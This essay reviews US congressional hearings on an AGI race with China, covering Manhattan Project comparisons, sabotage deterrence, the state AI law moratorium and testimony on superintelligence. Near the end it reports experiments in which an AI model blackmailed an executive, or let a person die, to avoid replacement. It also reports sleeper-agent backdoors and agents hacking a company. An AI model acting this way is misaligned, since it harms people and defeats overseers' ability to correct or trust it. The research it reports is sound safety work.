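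He was reminded of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military buildup. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

A reader named Seth replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that a 2017 document gives almost no evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, because nearly everyone had changed their minds about AI since then. He doubted that China was racing yet but thought an American race might provoke it into starting. Lovely answered that the commission's failure to find evidence for the claim was itself "pretty convincing evidence."

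That answer goes too far. The failure would mean a lot if the commissioners had searched hard for Chinese AGI projects, but the chapter shows little sign that they searched at all. They could have cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose founder had publicly named AGI as its goal. That would have been better evidence than anything in the chapter's pages on AI, although a company's ambition isn't a government program. Lovely showed only that Helberg's claim had no support in the report, and he said himself that he wasn't asserting the opposite.

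### The commissioners' defense

In February 2025, Kuiken and Randall Schriver, by then the commission's vice chair, defended the recommendation in an Axios interview, *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). DeepSeek had released a model a few weeks earlier that came close to the best American ones on many tests, and Axios asked whether this had made the recommendation more urgent.

Kuiken said he had told the other commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time. He didn't want the United States to rely on its intelligence agencies to announce one day that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. DeepSeek's success supported his point by showing that a Chinese company could surprise Americans, but it wasn't evidence of a state program to build AGI.

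Unlike Helberg's argument, Kuiken's doesn't require China to be racing to build AGI. It has some force, since a government that waits for proof that a rival is about to succeed may get the proof too late. But the same reasoning could justify a crash program for any technology that might prove decisive, so it can't show that AGI deserves one more than quantum computing does. Kuiken's argument also makes it less likely that the commissioners had seen secret proof of a Chinese AGI program, because he would then have had little need to argue for acting without proof.

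Axios also asked about the fear that people could lose control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that the country would have to confront them, but he mainly answered that he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese government. That addresses the danger that a hostile state might use AGI, but not the loss of control that Bourgon and Russell had described to the Senate a year earlier, which would make it matter much less which government had paid for the system.

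Schriver wasn't troubled by the lack of regulation. He didn't think the Trump administration was "completely allergic" to rules for AI, and he was more worried that Americans would be complacent while China surged ahead.

### How well the Manhattan Project fits

Kuiken told Axios that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had both been contracts with industry, and he imagined the AGI program working the same way. He was partly right about the Manhattan Project, in which the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, under contract. But the Army ran the project, and the government owned the plants, the plutonium and the bombs.

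AI in 2024 was nearly the reverse, since private companies owned the best models and the data centers and had their own customers and investors to please. The commission wrote about "acquiring" AGI without specifying whether the government would own the system, rent it, or only get to use it first. This matters for Kuiken's answer about control, because under an ordinary service contract a company would have AGI, not the American government.

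The wartime scientists also had a single goal, a working bomb, and could tell whether they had reached it by detonating one, as they did in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. There is no agreed equivalent test for AGI, and the commission's definition includes two different thresholds. The companies would also be developing a general technology that they could sell to hospitals and advertisers along the way. That would make the program harder to manage but less of a gamble, since a failed attempt at AGI would still leave useful data centers.

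The Manhattan Project's secrecy would also be hard to repeat. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, kept most of its workers from knowing what they were making. The commission proposed its program in a public report, and Congress would have had to debate at least some of the spending in public. Keeping the results from China might be even harder. The commission described Chinese companies building on openly released American models and renting chips they weren't allowed to buy. One of them, the voice recognition company iFlytek, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips after the US government blacklisted it in 2019.

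Despite wartime secrecy, spies passed the bomb's design to Moscow, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the American test. Seth used this history to argue that the winner of a race to AGI might not stay ahead for long. The commission's case for reaching AGI first depends on the lead lasting, but neither of the two steps it proposed for the program would protect the models from theft.

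The comparison also assumes a known rival. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany had a uranium program but never got close to a weapon, which American investigators established only in late 1944. Kuiken could point out that the bomb's proponents couldn't confirm their fear, and that waiting for proof would have been disastrous if Germany had been ahead. Lovely could reply that the fear turned out to be exaggerated, and that the project continued after the German threat was gone.

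Apollo would have been a closer match in some respects. NASA ran it in public, relied heavily on contractors, and had a visible Soviet rival. Lovely relayed a social media remark that the commission's decision not to use the name Apollo was telling.

### Would China let it happen?

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI. They argued that a Manhattan Project to build AGI before rivals did would provoke those rivals.

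Suppose China came to believe the United States was close to superintelligence. The United States might keep control of it and gain lasting dominance over China, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Chinese leaders could reasonably consider both outcomes worse than the risks of sabotage. Large data centers would be possible targets because they are hard to hide and defend. China might begin with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and in the extreme case bomb the data centers.

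The United States could do the same to China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They thought it would deter either country from trying to build superintelligence on its own. They wanted the United States to rely on this deterrence, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and strengthen its own economy and military, for example by making more chips at home.

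One objection is that sabotage deters only if each side can tell how close the other is to AGI. The program Kuiken described would run through several companies, and outsiders might not be able to tell a training run for AGI from one for a better chatbot. China might therefore attack too late to stop the project, or start a war by attacking work on a chatbot. An attack might also delay the project by only a few months, because the developers would still know their methods and could keep copies of the model elsewhere.

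Another objection is that if China would sabotage a federal AGI project, it would have almost as much reason to sabotage a private company that was about to succeed, so canceling the project would not remove the danger. The government would add more money and a public declaration that it intends to build AGI first. Seth worried about that declaration because he thought other countries would have little choice but to race if American intentions looked hostile. He wanted any call for a race to come with a promise to share the benefits with the whole world.

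### What became of the recommendation

In February 2025 the commissioners were still circulating the report among lawmakers and officials. Axios reported that Congress was largely focused on a budget bill, but expected work on specific legislation to pick up. That June, members of a House committee discussed the Manhattan Project comparison at a hearing on China. Congress later used the defense act for fiscal 2026 to create a Pentagon committee to study and plan for AGI, which is far less than a crash program to acquire it.

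The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) lists hearings on Chinese industrial policy, China's ties with Russia, Iran and North Korea, Southeast Asia and the Pacific Islands, space, energy, and supply chains. None of the hearing titles mentions AI. This is only weak evidence that the commissioners had lost interest in AGI, because none of the 2024 titles mentioned AI either.

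The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2025) lists in its contents a part called "Competition in Contested Frontiers", which opens with a chapter on innovation "flywheels". In 2024 the commission used the same word to describe how Nvidia's chips and software reinforce each other's sales, and to describe Huawei's attempt to build a Chinese equivalent. The 2024 and 2025 reports both came out in November, so the 2026 report was not yet due in early October 2026.

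## The 2025 hearings on winning the AI race, and the vote on state AI laws

The US-China commission had asked Congress to fund a race to AGI. In 2025, committees in both chambers held hearings about a race with China, but most of the members who wanted to win it talked about power plants, chips and selling American AI abroad. Republicans now controlled the Senate as well as the House, and Ted Cruz of Texas, who wanted fewer rules for AI companies, had replaced Maria Cantwell as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. That spring, House Republicans tried to bar states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws. Sam Altman expected OpenAI to build AGI within that period.

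### Superintelligence and electricity in April

On April 9, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Converting Energy into Intelligence." Two witnesses, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, had warned a month earlier in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a Manhattan Project for AGI would provoke China. Schmidt told the committee that if China reached superintelligence first, the global balance of power would change in ways nobody could predict.

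He also forecast that AI would raise data centers' electricity demand by 29 gigawatts by 2027, and further by 2030. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt, so meeting the 2027 forecast would take the output of about 29 new reactors in under three years.

The committee handles energy policy, and a member can vote for faster power line permits without deciding whether Schmidt is right about superintelligence. At a subcommittee hearing that June, Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chair, recalled a full committee hearing on the "existential opportunities and risks" of AI, according to the transcript, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI in the Everyday* (2025). He then talked about robocalls and the singer Randy Travis, who had used AI to recreate his voice after a stroke.

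### What Cruz wanted in May

Twenty-two of the Senate Commerce Committee's 28 members attended a hearing on May 8 that lasted more than three hours. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), said the hearing would examine how removing regulatory barriers could speed up innovation, so Cruz had apparently already decided that the barriers should go. He invited Altman; Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD; Michael Intrator, who runs CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI; and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. Unlike the Judiciary subcommittee in 2023, the committee heard from no academics or critics of the industry.

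In the Senate Commerce Committee transcript *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz argued that Congress should treat AI as it treated the internet in the 1990s, when it regulated lightly and, in 1998, passed a moratorium on internet taxes. He called it a ten-year moratorium, but the law set a three-year limit, which Congress later extended. Europe regulated heavily, and Cruz said that the American economy, which was about the same size as Europe's in 1993, is now more than 50% larger. He credited technology and shale drilling for nearly all of the difference. Because shale drilling is unrelated to internet rules, the comparison is weak evidence about their effects.

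Cruz said he would soon introduce a bill to create a regulatory "sandbox", where companies can try out products under relaxed rules. He also wanted to prevent "needless state overregulation." His example was California's S.B. 1047, a safety bill for frontier models, which he said had thankfully been "overwhelmingly defeated." In fact, the legislature passed the bill and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

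Cruz was suspicious even of technical standards, and called the word "standards" a code for regulations. Cantwell, now the committee's senior Democrat, thought standards would help American companies move faster, as shared protocols had on the internet. She asked each witness whether the country needed NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, to set standards for AI. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful."

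Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said he didn't think anyone, even on his side, was proposing European-style approval before release. But five months earlier, a Republican on the committee, Jerry Moran of Kansas, had cosponsored the bill that would have let the Commerce Department prohibit a model's release. During his turn, Moran asked about data privacy, cybersecurity and rural broadband, and didn't mention that bill.

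### How often AGI came up

In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) used "AGI" seven times. He called it a weakly defined term that generally meant a system able to "tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields." That definition is easier to meet than the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. At a 2016 hearing chaired by Cruz, Altman's cofounder Greg Brockman had said that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. Altman wrote that OpenAI was now confident of reaching it during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

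The chief executive had told the Senate committee in writing that his company would build AGI within four years, but he said none of this aloud. When his turn came, he left his script and talked about learning to program in an attic in St. Louis. No senator or witness said "AGI" during the questioning.

John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, the last senator in the first round, came closest when he asked Altman about "the singularity," which usually means the point at which AI systems improve themselves faster than people can follow. Altman said that tools that help create their own successors felt like the start of a new era of human history, and that people had to approach it with humility and some caution. Fetterman didn't ask a follow-up question.

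Other senators asked about household power bills, deepfakes, copyright and children who befriend chatbots. Gary Peters of Michigan said Altman had told him privately that AI could eliminate 70% of jobs or more. Altman did not dispute the number, and said society can adapt to a lot of change over time but this change might come unusually fast.

Andy Kim of New Jersey asked what the race was for. Smith had already said that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts most widely, and noted that 78% of people live outside both the United States and China. Altman told Kim that he wanted the whole world using American chips and services like ChatGPT. By that standard, a country could win without building AGI, or build it first and still lose if its rival's products were cheaper and easier to get. This goal is very different from the commission's, though Cruz and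 the commissioners both spoke of a race with China.

### Altman in 2023 and 2025

Cruz asked how harmful it would be if the United States created a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process" like Europe's. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." Two years earlier, he had proposed that a federal agency license the most powerful models.

| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
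|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | An agency should license models above a threshold and be able to revoke the license | A European-style approval process would be disastrous |
| Safety standards | The agency sets tests that a model must pass | The industry works out standards first, and a government body may then adopt them |
| Outside testing | Independent auditors check compliance | Outside testers are a critical part of OpenAI's own process |
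| Persuasion and manipulation | A model with this ability should need a license | No answer on whether to ban superhuman persuasion |
| Arrival of AGI | Might take a long time | Before January 2029 |
| China | Rules might let China get ahead | The same worry, with more emphasis |

In a written exchange with Altman, Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, noted that Altman expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence. He asked whether Congress should ban superhuman persuasion and what OpenAI was doing to prevent it. Altman replied that OpenAI's tools supported free expression, had robust guardrails and had no agenda. In 2023, models' ability to manipulate people had been among his greatest concerns.

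Altman still supported some regulation. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said no. He agreed with Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on the level of risk, and in written answers to Cantwell he said that NIST could help develop ways to measure what models can do. Cruz had also asked about a heavy-handed European system, which is easy to condemn. But a license required before a company releases a model is a form of prior approval, so Altman had reversed his main proposal.

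He explained to Schatz that he had become more afraid that regulation could go too far as he "learned more about how the world works." As an example, he said that OpenAI often had to launch new features later in the European Union because of a long approval process, and he thought that a country consistently months behind would struggle to compete. Competition with China may also have influenced him, but he told Cruz that the Chinese company DeepSeek was "not a huge deal," so its sudden rise probably wasn't the reason.

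Another possible explanation is commercial. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users by then, and OpenAI was building data centers for Stargate, a planned $500 billion investment, so a delayed release would cost it more than in 2023. But OpenAI had also become much larger, and Gary Marcus had warned that licensing would protect large companies from small ones, so commercial interest could also have been a reason to support licensing.

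His audience had also changed. In 2023 Altman testified to senators drawn to the idea of a new agency. In 2025 the chairman said that companies that had supported "such paternalism" were foolish. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that senators' thinking on AI had evolved and diverged in recent years. It is hard to know how much Altman changed his mind and how much he adjusted to his audience.

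In 2023 he had argued that the country would need licensing on the way to AGI, but not yet for that year's models. By his own forecast, AGI was now less than four years away. By his earlier reasoning, it was time to set up a licensing agency, and he did not explain in any of his 2025 answers why that reasoning no longer held.

### The ten-year moratorium

In his last question on May 8, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a "10-year learning period" during which states would not issue comprehensive AI regulation, or some other form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Altman wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but he liked the idea of one light federal approach. Su and Intrator broadly agreed. Smith did too, though he wanted the federal government to lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews," which Cruz had argued against for much of the morning.

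Within a week, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium into the year's main budget bill. It would have barred states and cities, with some exceptions, from enforcing laws that regulated AI models or systems. The House passed the bill by one vote on May 22. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said that she had voted for it without knowing about the moratorium and would otherwise have voted no.

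Supporters used the budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. But every provision in such a bill must have a real effect on federal spending or revenue, and a ban on state laws has little. Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal funding. In a later version, states that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure would have had to suspend their AI laws.

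Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium that exempted such laws and those on child safety, but she abandoned the deal a day later. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

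The result exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other senators who had supported his provision voted to remove it once it was going to lose anyway. A closer vote a week earlier would have better measured how many senators wanted states to keep regulating AI.

### Was AGI among the reasons?

Supporters of the moratorium mostly argued that AI companies could not comply with 50 sets of rules and still stay ahead of China. Altman told Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming that having to follow 50 sets of rules would be "quite bad", and Intrator worried about building an expensive data center in a state that later restricted its use.

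Opponents of the moratorium mostly talked about children, consumers, artists and the rights of states. At the June 4 House hearing, Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, called it "misguided and dangerous" because Congress had no strong federal rules to replace the state ones. The House Energy and Commerce Committee accepted for the record letters from the national associations of attorneys general and state legislatures, and statements from consumer groups.

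Neither side relied much on AGI, but a few people made arguments that could apply to it. Matsui said that a ten-year moratorium was too long when AI was developing so rapidly. Greene said that nobody knew what AI could do in ten years, and that it could be dangerous to stop states from regulating it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in The New York Times that June that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that the moratorium was too blunt.

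If Altman was right about AGI, the moratorium would have lasted for more than six years after AGI arrived. Unless Congress had acted first, states would have been unable to enforce AI laws when they might have needed them most. Someone who expects AGI by 2029 might well want the federal government to handle it, since a state can't do much about a system run by a company in another state. But that is a reason to pass a federal law, and the moratorium did not include one.

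### AGI before the House Oversight subcommittee

At a hearing of a House Oversight subcommittee on technology on September 17, 2025, the chair, South Carolina Republican Nancy Mace, this time brought up AGI herself. In the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), she says that some experts expect AGI "or the singularity" within a few years, while others think it is decades away or impossible. She didn't choose between these views, but she thought the future was too important to leave to chance and wanted to develop solutions "before it is too late."

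Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, spoke about AGI more than any other witness. He told the members that every leading American AI company was explicitly trying to build AGI and superintelligence, and that their leaders were "deadly serious." Citing METR's measurements of how long a task AI can handle, he said that GPT-5 could do tasks that take human engineers two hours and 17 minutes, and that if the trend continued, AI would handle tasks that take a full eight-hour workday in 8 to 14 months.

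It took less time than that. METR later put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. But Hammond didn't mention that METR's figure is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, a success rate that would be unacceptable in an employee.

Mace asked when the singularity would come. Hammond called 2026 "pretty aggressive" and leaned toward 2029. A few minutes later John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, mistakenly said Hammond had predicted 2026, then asked another witness for her date before Hammond could correct him.

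The other witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, was "far more skeptical" about AGI and existential threats in the foreseeable future because "we just do not know enough." This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust any particular date, but it doesn't show that AGI is far off. She also wanted the government to monitor the unknowns while it dealt with fraud and discrimination.

Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, read out a 1965 passage by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion," so the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Burlison stopped before the end of Good's sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

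### Could China gain most from American AGI?

Mace asked what would happen if China won the AI race. Hammond answered that the United States might build AGI while China got most of the economic growth from it.

Hammond said that over 40 years the United States had shifted from industry into services such as law, finance and entertainment. AGI would make this work cheap by making thinking abundant. Factories and their workers' practical knowledge would still be scarce, and China has far more of both. He did not expect robots to close the gap soon, because he thought they were many years from outperforming people at every physical task. He wanted to deny China the best chips to "buy time" while the United States rebuilt some of its industry.

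The argument depends on China getting access to AGI. Hammond expected that it eventually would, because each capability becomes much cheaper after the first company develops it. If the United States could keep AGI to itself for many years, it might use it to design better factories and catch up. Even so, he identified a gap in the commission's case for a race. The commission assumed that whoever acquired AGI first would benefit most, but with most earlier technologies, who benefited most depended at least as much on who put them to use as on who acquired them first.

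Hammond also told Mace that his biggest concern was "that we lose control in some manner," either of the AI systems themselves or of powerful capabilities as they spread. She responded by raising the danger of hackers attacking power grids and stealing medical records. Later she asked him in detail about chip smuggling and which bills would stop it. She didn't ask about any bill on loss of control. One such bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, was introduced in the Senate less than two weeks later.

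### Preemption since the vote

The campaign against state laws continued after the Senate's vote. At Mace's hearing, Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, asked again for a ten-year pause. She said that state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025 and that this patchwork was crippling startups. Turner Lee counted just over a hundred measures that had become law, in 38 states. Her count better reflects the burden on companies, because they only have to comply with bills that pass. She thought states should keep experimenting, since their attorneys general were often the ones protecting people from AI scams.

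The next day, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing called "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" The title refers to a common argument for preemption, that California's rules would in practice govern the whole country because its market is so large. Cruz had introduced his sandbox bill a week earlier. The bill would let companies apply for waivers from federal rules but would not change state laws.

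In December 2025, Republican leaders failed to get preemption into the annual defense act. President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with laws deemed burdensome. He also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill that would spare state laws on child safety, one of the issues that had helped defeat the moratorium. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and Congress does not appear to have passed a general preemption law by early October 2026, so states can still enforce their AI laws unless a court stops them.

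## The June 2025 House hearing on China and superintelligence

On June 25, 2025, seven weeks after the Senate Commerce hearing at which no senator said "AGI," the House Select Committee on China spent part of a morning hearing on superintelligence. The committee, formally the Select Committee on the Strategic Competition Between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party, can investigate and hold hearings but can't send bills to the House floor. It announced the hearing in *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), promising a discussion of the "AI Arms Race." The chairman, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, opened by calling AI the space race of the 21st century.

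*Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the official transcript from the House Select Committee on China, lists 16 members present. Fourteen of them, seven from each party, spoke during the session, which lasted an hour and forty minutes. They questioned Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic and its head of policy; and Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank.

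### Beall's two races

Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told the committee that the United States was in two races. The first was for commercial dominance, an economic, military and geopolitical contest with China that he called the ancient game of great power politics "played with new pieces." He described the second race, toward artificial superintelligence (ASI), as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system. He said a superintelligence without guardrails, in the wrong hands, could destroy electric grids or develop incurable viruses.

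He wanted to win the first race by keeping American chips and models from the Chinese military, cutting regulation, and getting AI to soldiers and intelligence analysts faster. For the second race, he asked Congress to set up a classified program to test AI systems for loss of control and for their use as weapons. Members would then have data before they had to decide anything. Clark wrote in his testimony that developers could game such tests if they weren't secret. Two senators put a testing program into a bill that September.

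Beall also suggested a narrow dialogue with China on limits to superintelligence. He said he was not proposing "Facebook friend requests" and set two conditions: uncontrollable systems would have to appear imminent, and the two countries would have to find a way to verify compliance.

The two races are hard to separate because the same companies run in both, with the same chips and often the same models. Deregulation that helps an American company beat a Chinese one might also bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare for it. Beall partly answered this when he told Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, that what mattered was the two countries' relative speed. The United States could keep its lead by slowing China down, without going as fast as possible itself. But that depends on effective export controls, and Beall himself cited an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000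 advanced chips into China the year before.

His timing for the dialogue is also questionable. Two rival governments would have to agree on methods for inspectors to check what goes on inside a data center. If they started only when dangerous systems looked imminent, they might not finish in time. Beall seemed aware of this kind of problem, and told another member that governments facing exponential change act either too early or too late.

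### Could anyone win the second race?

Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said the first country to reach artificial superintelligence would "likely emerge as the superpower of the 21st century" and set the rules for everyone else. He called for the urgency of the Manhattan Project and asked Clark whether the comparison was right. Clark said it was partly wrong, because private companies had built frontier AI, but that the country should keep the energy and computing power for the most powerful systems in the United States.

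Torres did not ask Beall, who had just told the committee why winning might not help. Torres instead used superintelligence to argue for solar power. He said China had built more than 400 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2024, compared with just over 50 in the United States, and that the Republican budget bill would all but repeal tax credits for clean energy.

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, took the opposite view. She began with budget cuts at federal agencies and whether AI companies should help pay for the power grid. Near the end of her time, she called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats and AGI a precursor to it. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems and affect the whole world, even if Americans managed theirs well. She also asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control and create an independent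 AGI or ASI that everyone would have to contend with.

If the answer to Tokuda's questions is yes, Torres's argument fails. A country that reaches superintelligence first gains nothing from a system that doesn't obey it, and a country that finishes second could still suffer from an accident caused by the winner. Tokuda had to request the answers in writing. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) replied that September to Democrats Seth Moulton of Massachusetts and Haley Stevens of Michigan, but not to Tokuda.

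### Fear, speed and safety

Mahnken (2025), in *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, warned that the United States could fail in two ways. It could be careless and let China steal its innovations and data, or it could "take counsel of our fears" and slow down until China overtook it. At the hearing he said he worried more that Americans would become too preoccupied with everything that could go wrong.

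He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risks. He was probably wrong, given China's safety rules for chatbots and the 2024 party document that Lovely had cited.

Mahnken also described China as a "fast follower" that takes in other countries' innovations and improves them. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that going faster is an odd response to such a rival, since the follower will follow at the new pace. This is a good objection to a policy of speed alone, but it is weaker against Mahnken's position, because he also wanted better defenses against theft and told the committee that leaving everything to the free market would be a mistake.

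Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said what the committee heard that morning had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. He concluded that the country had to win and asked about the risks of putting data centers abroad. He then asked Clark how much getting safety right would reduce America's chances of winning.

Clark said he had not seen a tradeoff so far. People buy cars because they have airbags and seat belts, he said, and carmakers enlarged their market by competing on safety. He said AI companies would do the same, and customers around the world would choose American models because they could trust them.

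The history of cars only partly supports Clark. American carmakers resisted safety requirements for decades, and federal rules required seat belts in new cars from 1968 and airbags from the late 1990s. Buyers also have a strong reason to pay for an airbag because it protects them, but less reason to pay for protection against an AI system that harms strangers, which is the kind of harm Beall and Tokuda were worried about. Johnson said he wanted to believe Clark, then turned to Mahnken, who agreed that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down.

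### Clark's date

Clark avoided the term AGI, preferring "powerful AI," which he compared to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter." He wrote in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) that it could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. On the morning of the hearing, Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025) previewed his other main point, that the country had to deal with safety and security as well as win.

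When members questioned him, he was less consistent about the date. He told LaHood that he expected "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026, and told Moulton that very powerful systems were single-digit years away. When Tokuda asked about the costs to society, he suggested revisiting the question in three or four years. These answers can all be true if the technology arrives in 2026 and its effects take longer, but members who each heard only one of them would have come away with different deadlines.

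By early October 2026, Clark's window was only beginning. Some signs favored him, such as METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides said in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the largest AI companies were increasingly using their own systems to run experiments, write code and drive research. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company that summer, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called in September for slower development of AI capabilities.

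That looks much closer to Clark's forecast than to the view that powerful AI was decades away. But he gave no test for a "country of geniuses" and said only that the technology "could be buildable," so it may still be unclear after early 2027 whether he was right. His company also sells the technology he was making forecasts about.

### Testing, and who should require it

Clark wanted Congress to fund more federal testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic had signed a voluntary testing agreement with the institute in August 2024 but kept full control over whether and when to release a model. In his September answers, Clark also asked Congress to authorize CAISI permanently.

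Clark's written testimony included Anthropic's own tests of DeepSeek's R1 model. An updated R1 refused to answer four of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that specialists considered concerning, while Anthropic's two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. In a written question to Clark, Stevens assumed that Claude "consistently" refused such requests, but by Clark's figures it refused about half of them. Because Anthropic was testing a competitor's product, it is fair to want a government office to repeat the tests. Clark made a similar argument and said that the government had more national security expertise than his company.

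Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether high-risk uses of AI should require minimum outside verification, even if the verifier only checked that a company had followed its own standards. Clark replied that it was too early because companies and the government first had to design and agree on the tests, ideally within a year. Mowshowitz thought the right answer was "yes," since Congress could start moving toward a requirement before the tests were final.

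Clark reasonably argued that a bad test written into law can be hard to remove, but his schedule left almost no time for legislation. If the tests took until June 2026 and powerful AI arrived at the end of that year, Congress would have had about six months to choose, write and pass a requirement. In July 2026, House members from both parties introduced the Frontier Act, which would require audits of AI developers. That September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that Congress had done little to rein in the industry.

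### The blackmail experiment

Several exchanges were about experiments at Anthropic. In one experiment, researchers asked the model Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it access to emails which implied that another AI system would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some scenarios, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to try to avoid being replaced. Clark said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly when tested, and that the situation was extreme and unlike anything yet seen in the real world.

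The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, brought up a harsher version. In that test, a man called Kyle wanted to replace an AI called Alex, and Alex could let him die. Krishnamoorthi asked whether Alex had chosen to save itself and "essentially, kill the human." Clark began to explain that researchers put models in edge cases and that models "sometimes" act this way. He said "Correct" when Krishnamoorthi pressed him for a yes.

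Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, imagined his own computer turning on him and using his banking data, and asked Clark whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it. But publishing research that shows the behavior exists doesn't stop Dunn's computer from doing it.

Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave normally for six months and then change. Clark said Anthropic's research had shown this to be possible. A developer can train a "sleeper agent," a model that seems normal until it is given a trigger phrase and then misbehaves, such as by writing insecure code. He estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to test a single model for this.

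An experiment designed to provoke blackmail can show that a model is capable of it, but gives little evidence of how often it would happen in an ordinary office. Even so, Anthropic's experiment had produced something close to one of the dangers that Bengio could only describe in 2023, a system that acts to avoid being replaced.

Clark drew a different lesson for the committee, that Americans could manage such risks at home but not in China. His doubt about China is plausible, since American officials have little access to Chinese laboratories. But the claim that Americans could manage the risks at home is hard to reconcile with his own account of how difficult sleeper agents are to find.

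### Moran's red line

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, spent most of his time on winning the AI race and on electricity. He then said that programmers don't write each rule an AI system follows, and that such systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, sometimes in ways people can't control. He asked how the United States could use this ability while stopping China from doing the same, and what red line China must not cross.

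Beall said the danger starts when an AGI-level system can build itself and its successors, and that government testers would have to be involved at that point. Clark added that nobody would want an AI that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design the next one. Moran agreed that this was a critical red line.

He had asked about a red line for China, but the danger Beall described would be the same in California. Clark's written testimony suggests that American companies were closer to it. Anthropic had measured how much various models could speed up the training of another AI model. DeepSeek's updated R1 achieved a median speedup of 8.5%, Claude Opus 4 achieved 200%, and an experienced human engineer achieved 400%. The test covered one narrow task, and Anthropic designed and ran it. But if automated research is the red line, a policy aimed only at China would not have covered the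 systems most likely to cross it first.

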